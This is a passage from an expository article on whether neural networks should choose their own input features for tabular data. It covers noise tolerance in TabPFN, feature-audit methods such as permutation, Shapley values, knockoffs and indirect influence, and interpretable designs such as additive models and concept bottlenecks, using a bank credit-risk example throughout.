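With a limited number of rows, some useless columns will line up with the outcome by chance, and a model that relies on them will predict new cases less well. *Variable or Feature Selection for Regression and Classification* (2019), a set of statistics notes, gives this as a reason not to use every available variable. Caruana and de Sa also found that giving their network noisy versions of A and B as extra inputs made predictions worse once the noise was large enough. They noted that the noisy inputs "explain away some of the training signal", leaving less of it to train the network to decode the clean ones. Later researchers described a similar mechanism, which they called gradient starvation.

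Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared neural networks with models that combine many decision trees in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* They used 45 real datasets, limited training to 10,000 rows, and tried about 400 settings of every model on each dataset so that no method would lose merely because of poor tuning. The tree-based models beat the neural networks at every tuning budget.

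To find out why, they ranked the columns of each classification dataset by importance, using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees. Removing up to half of the columns, least important first, barely affected the accuracy of a model based on boosted trees. A similar model trained on only the removed columns did very badly when those columns made up 20% of the table, and still quite badly at 50%. Most of the removed columns were therefore uninformative, not just redundant.

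Removing these columns narrowed the gap between the trees and a plain network, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. The second result matters more, because the removals depended on a ranking from a tree model, while the random columns were useless by construction. FT-Transformer, which first converts each column into its own list of learned numbers, was harmed less than the plain network.

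Grinsztajn and colleagues explain the plain network's weakness by rotation invariance. Take a table with one useful column, x1, and one column of noise, x2, and suppose that a borrower defaults when x1 is positive. Rotating the table by 45 degrees replaces the columns with

u = (x1 + x2)/√2 and v = (x1 − x2)/√2.

The rule is now that u + v is positive, and both columns contain a mixture of signal and noise. A decision tree tests one column at a time, so it needs one test for the original rule but many to approximate the new one with a staircase-shaped boundary. A plain network can represent both rules equally well. Its first layer multiplies the inputs x by a matrix of weights W, and if a rotation Q turns x into Qx, the weights WQᵀ produce the same results, because WQᵀQx = Wx. Since the random starting weights favor no direction, training is equally likely to arrive at either version of the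 rule.

In the original table, a model can ignore the noise just by ignoring x2, but a network that treats all rotations alike gets no benefit from this and has to learn the useful direction from the data. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a theorem that Andrew Ng published in 2004, which shows that for any learning method with this invariance, the number of training examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. When Grinsztajn and colleagues randomly rotated their real datasets, the plain network's accuracy stayed the same, while the other models' accuracy fell so far that the ranking reversed and the networks beat the trees.

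Physicists found the same weakness in a harder setting. In *Back to the Roots*, Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023) simulated a search for unknown particles, with 772 collisions of interest hidden among about 120,000 ordinary ones. They measured how much each classifier improved the statistical significance of the signal. With four well-chosen inputs, boosted trees improved it by a factor of 15 and a neural network by somewhat less. Adding five columns of random noise cut the network's best factor to below 4, while the trees still did clearly better than chance with 50 noise columns. When the physicists added real measurements instead, the network's performance rose or fell sharply depending on which ones they chose. So on small or difficult tables, a developer who trained a plain network on every input risked poor performance.

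### Pretrained models for tables

Newer models have removed much of that risk. TabPFN is a transformer trained once, on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table with known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of further rows in a single pass, without changing its weights. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested how well TabPFN tolerates unnecessary columns. Both work in risk management at TD Bank, where wide, untidy tables are routine.

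Hu and Ghelichi's artificial tables had 1,500 training rows, two classes and two informative columns. With six random columns added, TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.974. They then increased the number of columns in steps until 510 of the 512 were random, and the AUC stayed high and stable. In a second series, they kept the total at 512 but replaced between 1 and 128 of the random columns with nonlinear transformations of the informative ones, which could add no new information. The AUC again did not drop.

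The two series differed inside the model. A transformer computes attention weights, which set how much each column's internal representation draws on each of the others. When Hu and Ghelichi added only random columns, the two informative columns always received the most attention. When they added correlates, attention spread to them, and in some runs an informative column was no longer among the top two. They also applied SHAP, a widely used method that scores each input's contribution to a prediction. In a table with eight correlates, one informative column still ranked first, but the other dropped out of the top two.

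In *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 42 real datasets and to competing models. For every real column, they added seven useless ones, made by shuffling the rows of existing columns. The median loss in R², the share of the outcome's variation that a model's predictions explain, was 0.0014 for the second version of TabPFN and 0.0713 for TabDPT, another pretrained model. When they shuffled one useless column's values among the rows to be predicted, TabDPT's predictions changed more than TabPFN's on all 42 datasets.

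TabDPT compresses each row into a single representation, while TabPFN's second version keeps every cell separate. The models also differ in their pretraining data, so Zhao and colleagues trained two small transformers on identical artificial tasks, one of each design. In these tasks, only some of the columns affected the outcome, and the best possible estimate of column j's coefficient was

λ · q_j · c_j.

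Here c_j measures how closely column j tracks the outcome in the table, q_j is the probability, given all the data, that the column has any effect, and λ is a number slightly below 1 that allows for noise.

To see what q_j does, suppose a table has 50 rows, the noise level used in the study, and two columns with c values of 0.8 and 0.2. If both columns are known to matter, each q is 1 and the best estimates are 0.73 and 0.18. If exactly one column matters, q is about 0.998 for the first and 0.002 for the second, which gives estimates of 0.76 and almost exactly zero. This effectively switches off the second column, though which column is switched off depends on the table.

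When only one column in 10 or 20 mattered, the design with separate cells came much closer to the ideal predictions. When every column mattered, the two designs were about equally good. This fits Grinsztajn and colleagues' 2022 explanation that a model handles useless columns better if it doesn't mix them with the others at the start.

### Tolerating an input and showing that it was ignored

There is now good evidence that networks, at least those built like TabPFN, stay accurate when given superfluous inputs. But the case for leaving the choice to the network also includes the claim that someone can explain the model afterwards, and a flat accuracy curve doesn't support that claim. Hu and Ghelichi's two series gave similar curves, even though the model concentrated on the two informative columns in one and spread its attention across those columns and their substitutes in the other. They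 point out that this difference would not have been visible from the AUC alone, and that spreading attention makes it hard to identify the true explanatory variables.

The ideal calculation for Zhao and colleagues' tasks contains the missing list, since the q values show which columns were switched off. A trained transformer only approximates that calculation, and it outputs predictions, not q values. Even the ideal list would be ambiguous for redundant columns. If the one column that matters appeared twice in the table, nothing in the data would distinguish the two copies, and each would have a q of 1/2.

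Attention weights might substitute for the list. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025), which adapts TabPFN to tables with far more columns than rows, presents them as a built-in indication of which features are important, but leaves a systematic evaluation to future work. Hu and Ghelichi's results are a reason for caution. A large attention weight shows that the model used a column somewhere in its calculations, but not that its output would change if the column did, or that the task needs the column. Hu and Ghelichi's tables were entirely artificial, so nobody yet knows whether real correlated columns divide attention in the same way.

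A defender of this view can answer that for many purposes none of this matters. Someone who dictates a message to a phone can see whether the words are right and does not need a list of sound frequencies. A chemist who uses a network to pick promising drug molecules will test them in a laboratory anyway. Guyon and Elisseeff's checklist for practitioners gives cost, speed and understanding the data as example reasons to prune inputs, and suggests combining features if there is no need to prune. On this reasoning, the developer of a dictation system should use whatever inputs make it most accurate and spend the time saved collecting more data.

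The reply is convincing when mistakes are quick and inexpensive to find. It is weaker for the bank, because a loan can take years to default. If one credit bureau changed how it calculates its score, the bank's network might misjudge thousands of borrowers before its measured accuracy fell. The bank could limit the damage by checking the affected predictions as soon as the bureau announced the change, but only if it already knew how much the network relied on that score.

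## The case for auditing the trained model

A second view is that the bank's only problem is not knowing which inputs its network relies on. If so, training needs no new restrictions, as long as someone then tests the finished network feature by feature and records the results.

"Feature audit" is a broad term. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, use "audit" to mean testing a finished model that the auditor cannot retrain and may not be able to look inside. They contrast this with feature selection, which looks for inputs that would help a model that has not been trained yet. In a wider sense, the term also covers attributions, which score each input's share in a prediction, and retraining experiments, which show which inputs a network could do without. The same tests can help an organization check that it collects no more data than it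 needs, and researchers have adapted some of them to learned features.

Different audit procedures measure use, need or association, so an audit result means little unless the auditor names the procedure.

### Testing inputs one at a time

The four-column table from the first section shows the differences. A borrower defaults when A (lost job) and C (no savings) both equal 1. B is a copy of A, and N is a coin toss. Suppose the trained network outputs B × C, which is right on every row and ignores A and N.

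**Gradient sensitivity** measures how much a small change in an input changes the result. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (Song and Li, 2019) calculates it from the training loss L.

1. Rescale the columns to a similar spread, so that units don't affect the scores.
2. For each row i, calculate ∂L_i/∂x_j, the rate at which the loss changes with input j.
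3. Average the squares over the n rows:

S_j = (1/n) Σ (∂L_i/∂x_j)².

The score shows whether the network uses an input, though only for small changes to that input. Scoring all the inputs takes one forward and one backward pass through the data, but the auditor needs access to the network's internals. Song and Li used the gradient of the loss because the loss is a single number however many outputs a network has. But in their linear example, S_j equals the squared weight of input j times the mean squared error, so every input would score zero if the model fit every row perfectly. The gradient of the output, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, doesn't have this problem.

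**Permutation importance** needs only the network's predictions.

1. Measure the network's accuracy on test rows.
2. Shuffle the values of column j among the rows and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the same network on the shuffled table and subtract:

P_j = acc(X, Y, f) − acc(X₋ⱼ, Y, f),

where X is the table, Y the outcomes, f the network and X₋ⱼ the table with column j shuffled.

4. Repeat with several shuffles and average the results.

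This also shows whether the network uses a column, and the randomization test by Shah and colleagues was a version of it. In the example, shuffling B causes an error whenever C = 1 and the new value of B differs from the old one. That happens on a quarter of the rows, so P_B is 25 percentage points. Shuffling A changes nothing. For a hundred columns and ten shuffles each, the network has to process the test rows 1,000 times, but no training is needed.

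**Removal with retraining** answers the question of need.

1. Train a network on all columns and measure its accuracy on test rows.
2. Delete column j and train a new network of the same kind from scratch.
3. Subtract:

R_j = acc(f) − acc(f₋ⱼ),

where f₋ⱼ is the new network, tested without column j.

4. Repeat both trainings from different random starts and average the results.

In the example, R_C is 25 points, while R_A and R_B are both zero because columns A and B are copies and either can replace the other. Calculating these values requires a full training run for each column with each random start.

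### Shapley values

The bank may also want to explain a single decision. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces the standard tool, the Shapley value, using the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the average amount by which their arrival raises the profit. The same definition applies to a network, with inputs in place of employees and the prediction in place of profit.

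1. Pick a borrower. For any set S of inputs, let v(S) be the network's average output when the inputs in S keep this borrower's values and the others take their values from randomly chosen rows.
2. For every set S that lacks input i, calculate how much adding i changes v.
3. Take the weighted average:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (|D| − |S| − 1)! / |D|! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where D is the set of all inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over all sets S without i. The weight in square brackets is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

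Take a network that receives only A and C, which are independent and each equal 1 half the time, and outputs A × C. A borrower has lost their job but has savings, so A = 1, C = 0 and the output is 0. The four values needed are

v(∅) = 1/4, v({A}) = 1/2, v({C}) = 0, v({A, C}) = 0.

With two inputs, both weights are 1/2:

φ_A = ½(1/2 − 1/4) + ½(0 − 0) = 1/8

φ_C = ½(0 − 1/4) + ½(0 − 1/2) = −3/8.

The two values add up to −1/4, which is this borrower's prediction of 0 minus the average prediction of 1/4. The job loss pushed the prediction up, and the savings pushed it down three times as much.

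Values calculated this way describe how the model uses its inputs. An analyst could instead fill in the missing inputs only from rows that match the borrower on the inputs in S. Chen and colleagues note that this spreads credit over correlated inputs, including ones the model doesn't use, so the values reflect both the model's use of an input and that input's correlation with others. The two methods give the same values only when the inputs are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

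A third option is to set missing inputs to a fixed value such as zero. Chen and colleagues use a linear model of height, weight and gender to show that the attributions can then depend on how an input is coded. The attribution for a man's gender is 0 if the table codes men as 0, and −10 if it codes them as 1, although the model's predictions are the same. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that studies should report them. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

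Exact calculation is infeasible for a wide table because the number of sets of inputs doubles with every added column. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms that make the calculation feasible, either by sampling those sets or by using the structure of a particular kind of model.

### Catching proxies

In the example, neither shuffling A nor removing it makes the network's predictions worse, even though they depend entirely on whether someone has lost their job. This matters if A is something the bank is not allowed to consider. Adler and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used the zip code, which is closely linked to race in a segregated city. A test that only changes or deletes the race column would detect no influence.

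Their indirect-influence audit, which they call gradient feature auditing, erases from the other columns whatever would predict the audited one.

1. Sort the rows into groups by their value in the audited column, using ranges if it holds numbers.
2. In every other numerical column, replace each value with the median of the values at the same rank in all the groups:

Q*(u) = median of Q_x(u) over all groups x,

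where Q_x(u) is the value below which a fraction u of group x lies. For categories, the method changes as few entries as it can to give every group the same proportions.

3. Neutralize the audited column too, run the unchanged network on the altered table, and record how much accuracy it loses.
4. Repeat with partial erasure, in steps of a tenth, to see how accuracy declines along the way.

If one group has incomes of 20, 30 and 40 thousand and the other has 40, 50 and 60, both have 30, 40 and 50 after the second step. Each borrower keeps their rank within the group, so the column retains much of its other information, but you can no longer infer a borrower's group from their income.

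For the network that outputs B × C, auditing A makes B as random as a coin toss. The three tests then give the following losses of accuracy, in percentage points.

| Column | Shuffled | Removed, network retrained | Indirect influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (lost job) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| B (copy of A) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| C (no savings) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| N (coin toss) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column measures how much the network relies on the information in an input, regardless of which input column supplies it. This is broader than whether the network uses that particular input, and different from whether it needs that input.

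Adler and colleagues tested this on a table in which one column held the row number, another held twice that number and a third held its negative. The row number determined the class, and a decision tree learned to use only the first column. Randomizing either of the other two columns, as an earlier method does, changed none of the tree's predictions. The indirect audit of either column left only 53% of predictions unchanged, about what guessing would give. Redundancy also occurred naturally in a census dataset, which recorded education both as a category and as a number. The randomizing method scored these columns 0.98 and 0.92, where 1 means no influence, while the indirect audit scored both 0.65.

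The audit's designers acknowledge that it can't guarantee to remove all information about the audited column, because it alters only one column at a time. If the audited column equals 1 exactly when two other columns differ, those two may each fail to predict it alone, and the procedure would then leave both intact. A network that combined them could still recover the audited column. The neural networks in the experiments also had at most one hidden layer, so the results provide little evidence about deep networks.

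The audit's results also depend on how good the model is. On data about 1,000 German borrowers, the audit ranked the inputs in a noisy and apparently arbitrary order. The ranking became fairly consistent across three kinds of model once Adler and colleagues measured changes in each model's predictions instead of its accuracy. The experiments, including training, took between 13 seconds and just over three hours.

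### How many selections are false?

These scores have no natural cutoff, and in a wide table, an auditor who keeps every column with a positive score will keep many useless ones. Statisticians therefore try to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless columns among those selected. If an auditor selects 20 columns and two are useless, the share is 0.1.

Model-X knockoffs do this by giving every input a synthetic twin. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, adapted the method to neural networks.

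1. For each input x_j, build a twin. Swapping any inputs with their twins must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and the twins must add no information about the outcome to what the original inputs supply.
2. Train a network on originals and twins together, and measure the importance of each original, Z_j, and of its twin, Z̃_j.
3. Calculate W_j = Z_j² − Z̃_j².
4. Choose a target rate q and find the smallest threshold t for which

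(1 + number of inputs with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q.

Select the inputs with W_j ≥ t.

A useless input is as likely to score below its twin as above it, so the number of inputs that score clearly below their twins estimates how many useless inputs score clearly above theirs. If 20 inputs have W_j ≥ t and three have W_j ≤ −t, adding one to the three gives a ratio of 4/20, which just meets a target of 0.2.

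For normally distributed inputs, the twins can be drawn using the table's correlations. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) describes a common recipe. When two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, this recipe gives each twin a correlation of 0.9 with the other input and 0.8 with its own original. When the correlation is 0.5 or less, a twin can be entirely uncorrelated with its original, which makes a useful input much easier to tell from its twin. If the two inputs are exact copies, the swapping rule forces each twin to equal its original, so the comparison can select neither input. As *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) explains, the method assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on the inputs, but it does assume that their joint distribution is known. In practice, analysts have to estimate that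 distribution.

When Lu and colleagues fed originals and twins into a plain network, it often found almost none of the relevant inputs. Their method, DeepPINK, adds a first layer in which each input competes directly with its twin. They tested both networks on 1,000 rows with 50 to 3,000 inputs, ten of them relevant, a nonlinear outcome and a target false discovery rate of 0.2. DeepPINK always found at least 98% of the relevant inputs, and its false discovery rate stayed between 0.02 and 0.13. The plain network found between 0 and 89% of them. On real data on HIV drug resistance, DeepPINK selected 18 mutations for one drug, all on an existing list of mutations linked to treatment with drugs of that class.

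Liao and colleagues got a much worse result from DeepPINK in a single comparison on simulated data in which 33 of 100 inputs were relevant. DeepPINK selected three inputs, two of them irrelevant. The type of outcome may partly explain the difference, since Liao and colleagues used two classes, whereas Lu and colleagues simulated numerical outcomes. Liao and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for every distribution, because their own knockoff filters exceeded the target rate on some skewed inputs.

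Knockoffs test whether an input is needed, meaning that it adds information the other inputs don't provide. DeepPINK trains its own network on the original inputs and their knockoffs, so it can't show which inputs an existing network uses.

Song and Li's method, SurvNet, combines gradient sensitivity with removal and retraining. It adds as many decoy columns as real ones, made by shuffling values from the table. It then repeatedly deletes the columns the network is least sensitive to and continues training from the current weights. If r₀ decoys and r₁ real columns remain, the estimated false discovery rate is r₀/r₁, and the procedure stops when this falls to the target. Unlike knockoffs, the decoys do not preserve the correlations between columns.

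In one test, 64 of 784 columns differed between two classes in their spread but not their average. A network given all 784 had an error of 49.42% on new data, which is close to guessing. After SurvNet's selection, which kept an average of 23 relevant columns and 3.4 irrelevant ones, the error was 0.47%. An audit can discard relevant inputs when the network is inaccurate. SurvNet lost the other 41 relevant columns mostly because the first network was too inaccurate for its sensitivities to mean much, and deleting columns more slowly kept more of them.

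In another test, Song and Li randomly divided images of handwritten zeros into two classes and shifted the values of 64 pixels in one class. SurvNet found 59.36 of these pixels on average, with a false discovery rate of 0.107 against a target of 0.1. Song and Li counted every unshifted pixel as useless, which is debatable because neighboring pixels vary together. An unshifted pixel can therefore act as a suppressor variable, and some of the "false" selections may have improved the predictions.

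### A guarantee without training

*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects features without gradient descent. For independent inputs that each follow a standard normal distribution, the method works as follows.

1. For each row, form the matrix T(x) = xxᵀ − I, whose entries are x_j² − 1 on the diagonal and x_j·x_k elsewhere.
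2. Multiply it by the row's outcome y and average over the rows.
3. Find the leading eigenvectors of the result, the directions in which its entries are strongest.
4. Keep the inputs that have large weights in those directions.

If y = x1² and x2 is useless, the average of y(x1² − 1) is 3 − 1 = 2 and all other entries average zero, so the method keeps x1 and drops x2. If y = x1 instead, every entry averages zero and the method misses x1, because it detects curvature and a straight line has none. For linear relations, Du and colleagues recommend a different screening method.

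They prove that the method recovers exactly the right set of inputs with probability at least 1 − ν if the number of rows n satisfies

n ≥ C(log²ν + p²),

where p is the number of inputs and C is a constant. An added screening step reduces the requirement to roughly s·log p rows for s relevant inputs. The proof covers a wide class of smooth functions but requires, among other conditions, inputs without heavy tails and a known or well-estimated input distribution. Because C has no stated value, the theorem can't tell a bank with a hundred columns how many loans it needs.

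In practice, the method misses some relevant inputs when inputs are correlated. In a simulation with 3,000 inputs and 2,000 rows, it found all the relevant inputs when the columns were independent, but only 93% when neighboring columns had a correlation of 0.5 and 79% at 0.6. False selections remained very rare. With 200 inputs and 5,000 rows, selecting inputs and training the final network took 0.85 seconds, compared with 9 to 13 seconds for LassoNet, a network with built-in feature selection. Because the method works from the data alone, it identifies the inputs the task needs. An auditor would still have to test the bank's network to find out whether it uses the same inputs.

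### An audit from start to finish

These procedures work best together. An audit of the bank's network could start by grouping correlated columns, because columns that can replace each other give misleading results when tested separately. Pairwise correlations find most duplicates but can miss a column that several others jointly determine, such as the fourth of four color columns. To catch these, a more careful auditor would also train a small model to predict each column from the rest.

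Next, the auditor shuffles each group as a block, so that the values within it still come from the same borrower. In the four-column table, shuffling A and B together lowers the score by 25 points, and so does retraining without either column. The two tests gave different results for B when columns were tested one at a time.

The groups whose shuffling costs little are candidates for removal. Retraining without each of them shows whether the task needs them, and repeating this from several random starts shows whether the result is stable. If the hundred columns fall into 30 groups, of which 20 are candidates, the costs are:

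| Stage | Work | Full trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Group the columns | 4,950 correlations, or 100 small models | 0 |
| Shuffle each of 30 groups ten times | 300 runs on the test rows | 0 |
| Retrain without each of 20 groups | 20 new networks and one with all columns | 21 |
| Use ten random starts | the previous stage ten times over | 210 in total |

If one training run takes an hour, the audit takes nearly nine days on one machine. Removing columns one at a time would take almost six years, because it requires 5,050 runs for each random start. Even the shorter audit is impractical for a network that takes a month to train, so its auditors have to rely on tests that don't involve retraining.

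The random starts take a lot of computation, but skipping them is risky. Song and Li ran SurvNet 25 times on images of handwritten fours and nines, and any two runs agreed on only about 77% of the selected pixels. Using the same decoys in every run raised agreement only to 79%, so most of the variation came from training itself.

Liao and colleagues repeated the training ten times and kept the inputs that at least half of the runs selected. In a test with 33 relevant inputs among 100, this vote raised the share of relevant inputs that one of their filters found from 43% to 79%. For another filter, it cut false selections from 15% to zero but also lowered the share found from 94% to 48%, because too few runs selected the weaker inputs. Twenty or fifty trainings gave almost the same results as ten.

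Before deleting the candidates, the auditor should retrain without all of them at once, in case two groups were each dispensable only because the other was present. The retrained network may depend on a different bureau's score than the old one did, so the bank has to repeat the shuffling tests before using it, and again after every later retraining.

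## The case for making the choice visible by design

A third view is that the bank should avoid these repeated audits by using a constrained architecture, a model whose structure limits or shows which features can affect its output. Developers could then look at the model itself to see which inputs it uses.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of this view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such a model has a form that people have restricted so that it is useful to them or fits what they know about the subject. For example, a bank might require that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. Rudin offers no single definition because interpretability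 depends on the field, but she notes that models of tabular data are often easier to interpret when they use few inputs.

Part of the argument is that explanations of opaque models can be inaccurate. Many explanations are second models, simple enough to read, that imitate the opaque one. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, and one that matches the original on 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%. Even a close imitation can rely on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation can use race even if the original doesn't.

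The four-column table from the first section gives an extreme case. If the bank's network computes B × C, an imitation that computes A × C will match every prediction but identify the wrong column. Shuffling and gradient tests avoid this problem because they work on the network itself, so they would correctly identify B. Rudin objects that gradient-based heat maps of images leave too much out. In one example, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Each map shows which pixels the network is sensitive to but not what it does with them.

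Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same data. This set is often large because data are finite. If it contains many models that differ from one another, some are probably close to a simple function, which would then also be accurate. Rudin presents this as a plausible argument, not a proof.

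One example is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if they are male and aged 18 to 20, if they are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or if they have more than three. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, yet its error rates on the same data are similar. A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 entries is

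1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73,

compared with 0.03 for a form with three entries.

Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would only require organizations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *No silver bullet*, a reply to this line of argument, objects that nobody has rigorously defined an interpretable model, which would make the stronger rule hard to enforce. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many real problems are too complex for interpretable models. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can interpret it.

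### The pneumonia models

A medical study from the mid-1990s shows what a readable model can reveal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts how researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs.

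A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent high-risk patients home.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma column and retraining, but they chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, for example, a network might have rated them as low-risk. An auditor who varied each input in turn might well have found the asthma pattern, but could not have ruled out similar patterns that appear only in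 combinations of inputs.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible but still readable model on records of 14,199 of these patients, with 46 inputs each. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original study hadn't noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The model's heart rate curve also exposed a quirk in the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The hospitals had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

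### Additive models

The model in this study is an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. For a probability p, it has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k),

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that a person can plot. Suppose the bank's constant is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of default. If a borrower's late payments add 1.5 and their income subtracts 0.4, the total is −1.1 and the risk is 25%. Anyone can check each step on the plots.

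The two common types differ in how they fit the curves. An explainable boosting machine builds each column's curve from many shallow decision trees that use only that column, each added in a small step to correct the remaining errors. A neural additive model gives each column its own small neural network and trains all the networks together. In both, a column with a flat curve has no effect on the prediction.

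Additive models can't represent every relationship. Suppose that the outcome is 1 exactly when two yes-or-no columns differ, and let s(a, b) be the model's total for values a and b. Because the contributions simply add up,

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0).

To be correct, the model would need both totals on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. The model will get at least one of the four combinations wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 75% if all four are equally common. Caruana and colleagues therefore fitted the single curves first, then searched the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that matter jointly. They added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and a reader can view each added pair as a heat map.

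Kolmogorov-Arnold networks relax the form further. They pass each input through its own curves, add the results, and pass the sums through a second set of curves. This handles the example above, since a second curve that is high at a + b = 1 and low at 0 and 2 gives the right answer every time. Because all the first-layer parameters for one input form a separate block, *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Akazan and Mbingui, 2025) scores an input by the size of its block, by the output's sensitivity to the input, or by the loss in accuracy when the block is set to zero. The selected columns generally worked about as well as those from established methods, although one of the size-based scores discarded too many columns when the outcome was a number. The drawback is that a single curve no longer shows an input's effect. In the example, raising a raises the output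 when b = 0 and lowers it when b = 1.

Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem, called concurvity, in which different sets of curves give the same predictions. Suppose the bank's table contains monthly and annual salary, both rescaled to the same value x, and risk falls with income as −x. The model could use −x for one column and a flat curve for the other. It could also use −3x for annual salary and +2x for monthly salary, which add up to the same −x. A developer who plotted the second version would see risk rising with monthly salary. If the developer then deleted that curve as a mistake, as the pneumonia researchers proposed to do with asthma, the remaining −3x curve would triple the effect of income.

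The data restrict the curves more when columns are correlated than when they are exact copies, but still not completely. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs and retraining would change the curves for the correlated inputs that remain. Their asthma repair has the same weakness. If the wheezing curve had included part of the effect of intensive care, setting the asthma curve to zero would not have removed it.

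A concurvity regularizer addresses this by adding to the training error a multiple of

the average of |corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))| over all pairs of columns,

where corr is the correlation between two contributions across the training rows. If the two salary curves are the straight lines −a·x and −(1 − a)·x, their correlation is 1 or −1 unless one of them is flat. The penalty therefore removes the misleading pair of curves. But it is equally low whichever column is flat, so the choice of column remains arbitrary. A strong penalty can also reduce accuracy. The two credit-bureau scores from the third section are correlated because both track default, and a model pushed to use only one of them would make about twice as many errors.

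### Concept bottlenecks

Plotting a curve for each input doesn't help much with photographs, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. A concept bottleneck model uses the raw inputs to predict named concepts, such as "has whiskers" or "has a long snout", and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. People have to choose the concepts and label them in the training data, but they can then see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong.

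The main failure is leakage, which means that a concept's score carries information about something other than the concept. Take the four-column table, where default requires both job loss (A) and a lack of savings (C), and suppose the bank's only concept is job loss. If the bottleneck passed on nothing but the true value of A, the best attainable accuracy would be 75%, since half of the borrowers who have lost their jobs default. But the first stage could learn these scores:

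| Borrower | Score for "lost job" | Rounded | Defaults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a job | 0.1 | no | no |
| lost job, has savings | 0.6 | yes | no |
| lost job, no savings | 0.9 | yes | yes |

Every rounded score is correct, so the concept seems to work perfectly. The second stage can reach 100% accuracy by predicting default whenever the score is above 0.75. The bank would believe its decisions depended only on job loss, although they also depended on savings.

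The bank could instead pass on only the rounded answers. Accuracy then drops to 75%, which shows how much the model relied on leakage. Adding "no savings" as a second concept restores accuracy to 100%, so the original list of concepts was incomplete. Training the first stage separately, without the outcomes, stops rewarding it for encoding extra information in the scores. But the scores can still differ between borrowers with the same rounded answer, so some information may leak anyway.

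Even without leakage, a bottleneck makes only part of the choice visible. Its first stage is an ordinary network, so if it is trained on the earlier photographs of dark dogs and light cats, it may learn to predict "has a long snout" from brightness, and the label will not show this.

Rudin describes a related design for images that doesn't require people to name concepts. A prototype network compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a reader can see that it treats two parts as similar without knowing whether the reason is color or shape.

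### Sparse input layers

An additive model can still use all hundred of the bank's columns. Caruana and colleagues trained one to predict hospital readmissions from 3,956 inputs. It had 4,456 terms, far too many to read in full, so they examined individual patients, starting with the terms that added most to each patient's risk. A sparse input layer is more restrictive because it excludes some inputs from the network.

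In Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, the authors do this by adding a skip connection, a direct link from each input to the output that bypasses the hidden layers. The prediction is

θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d·x_d + g(x),

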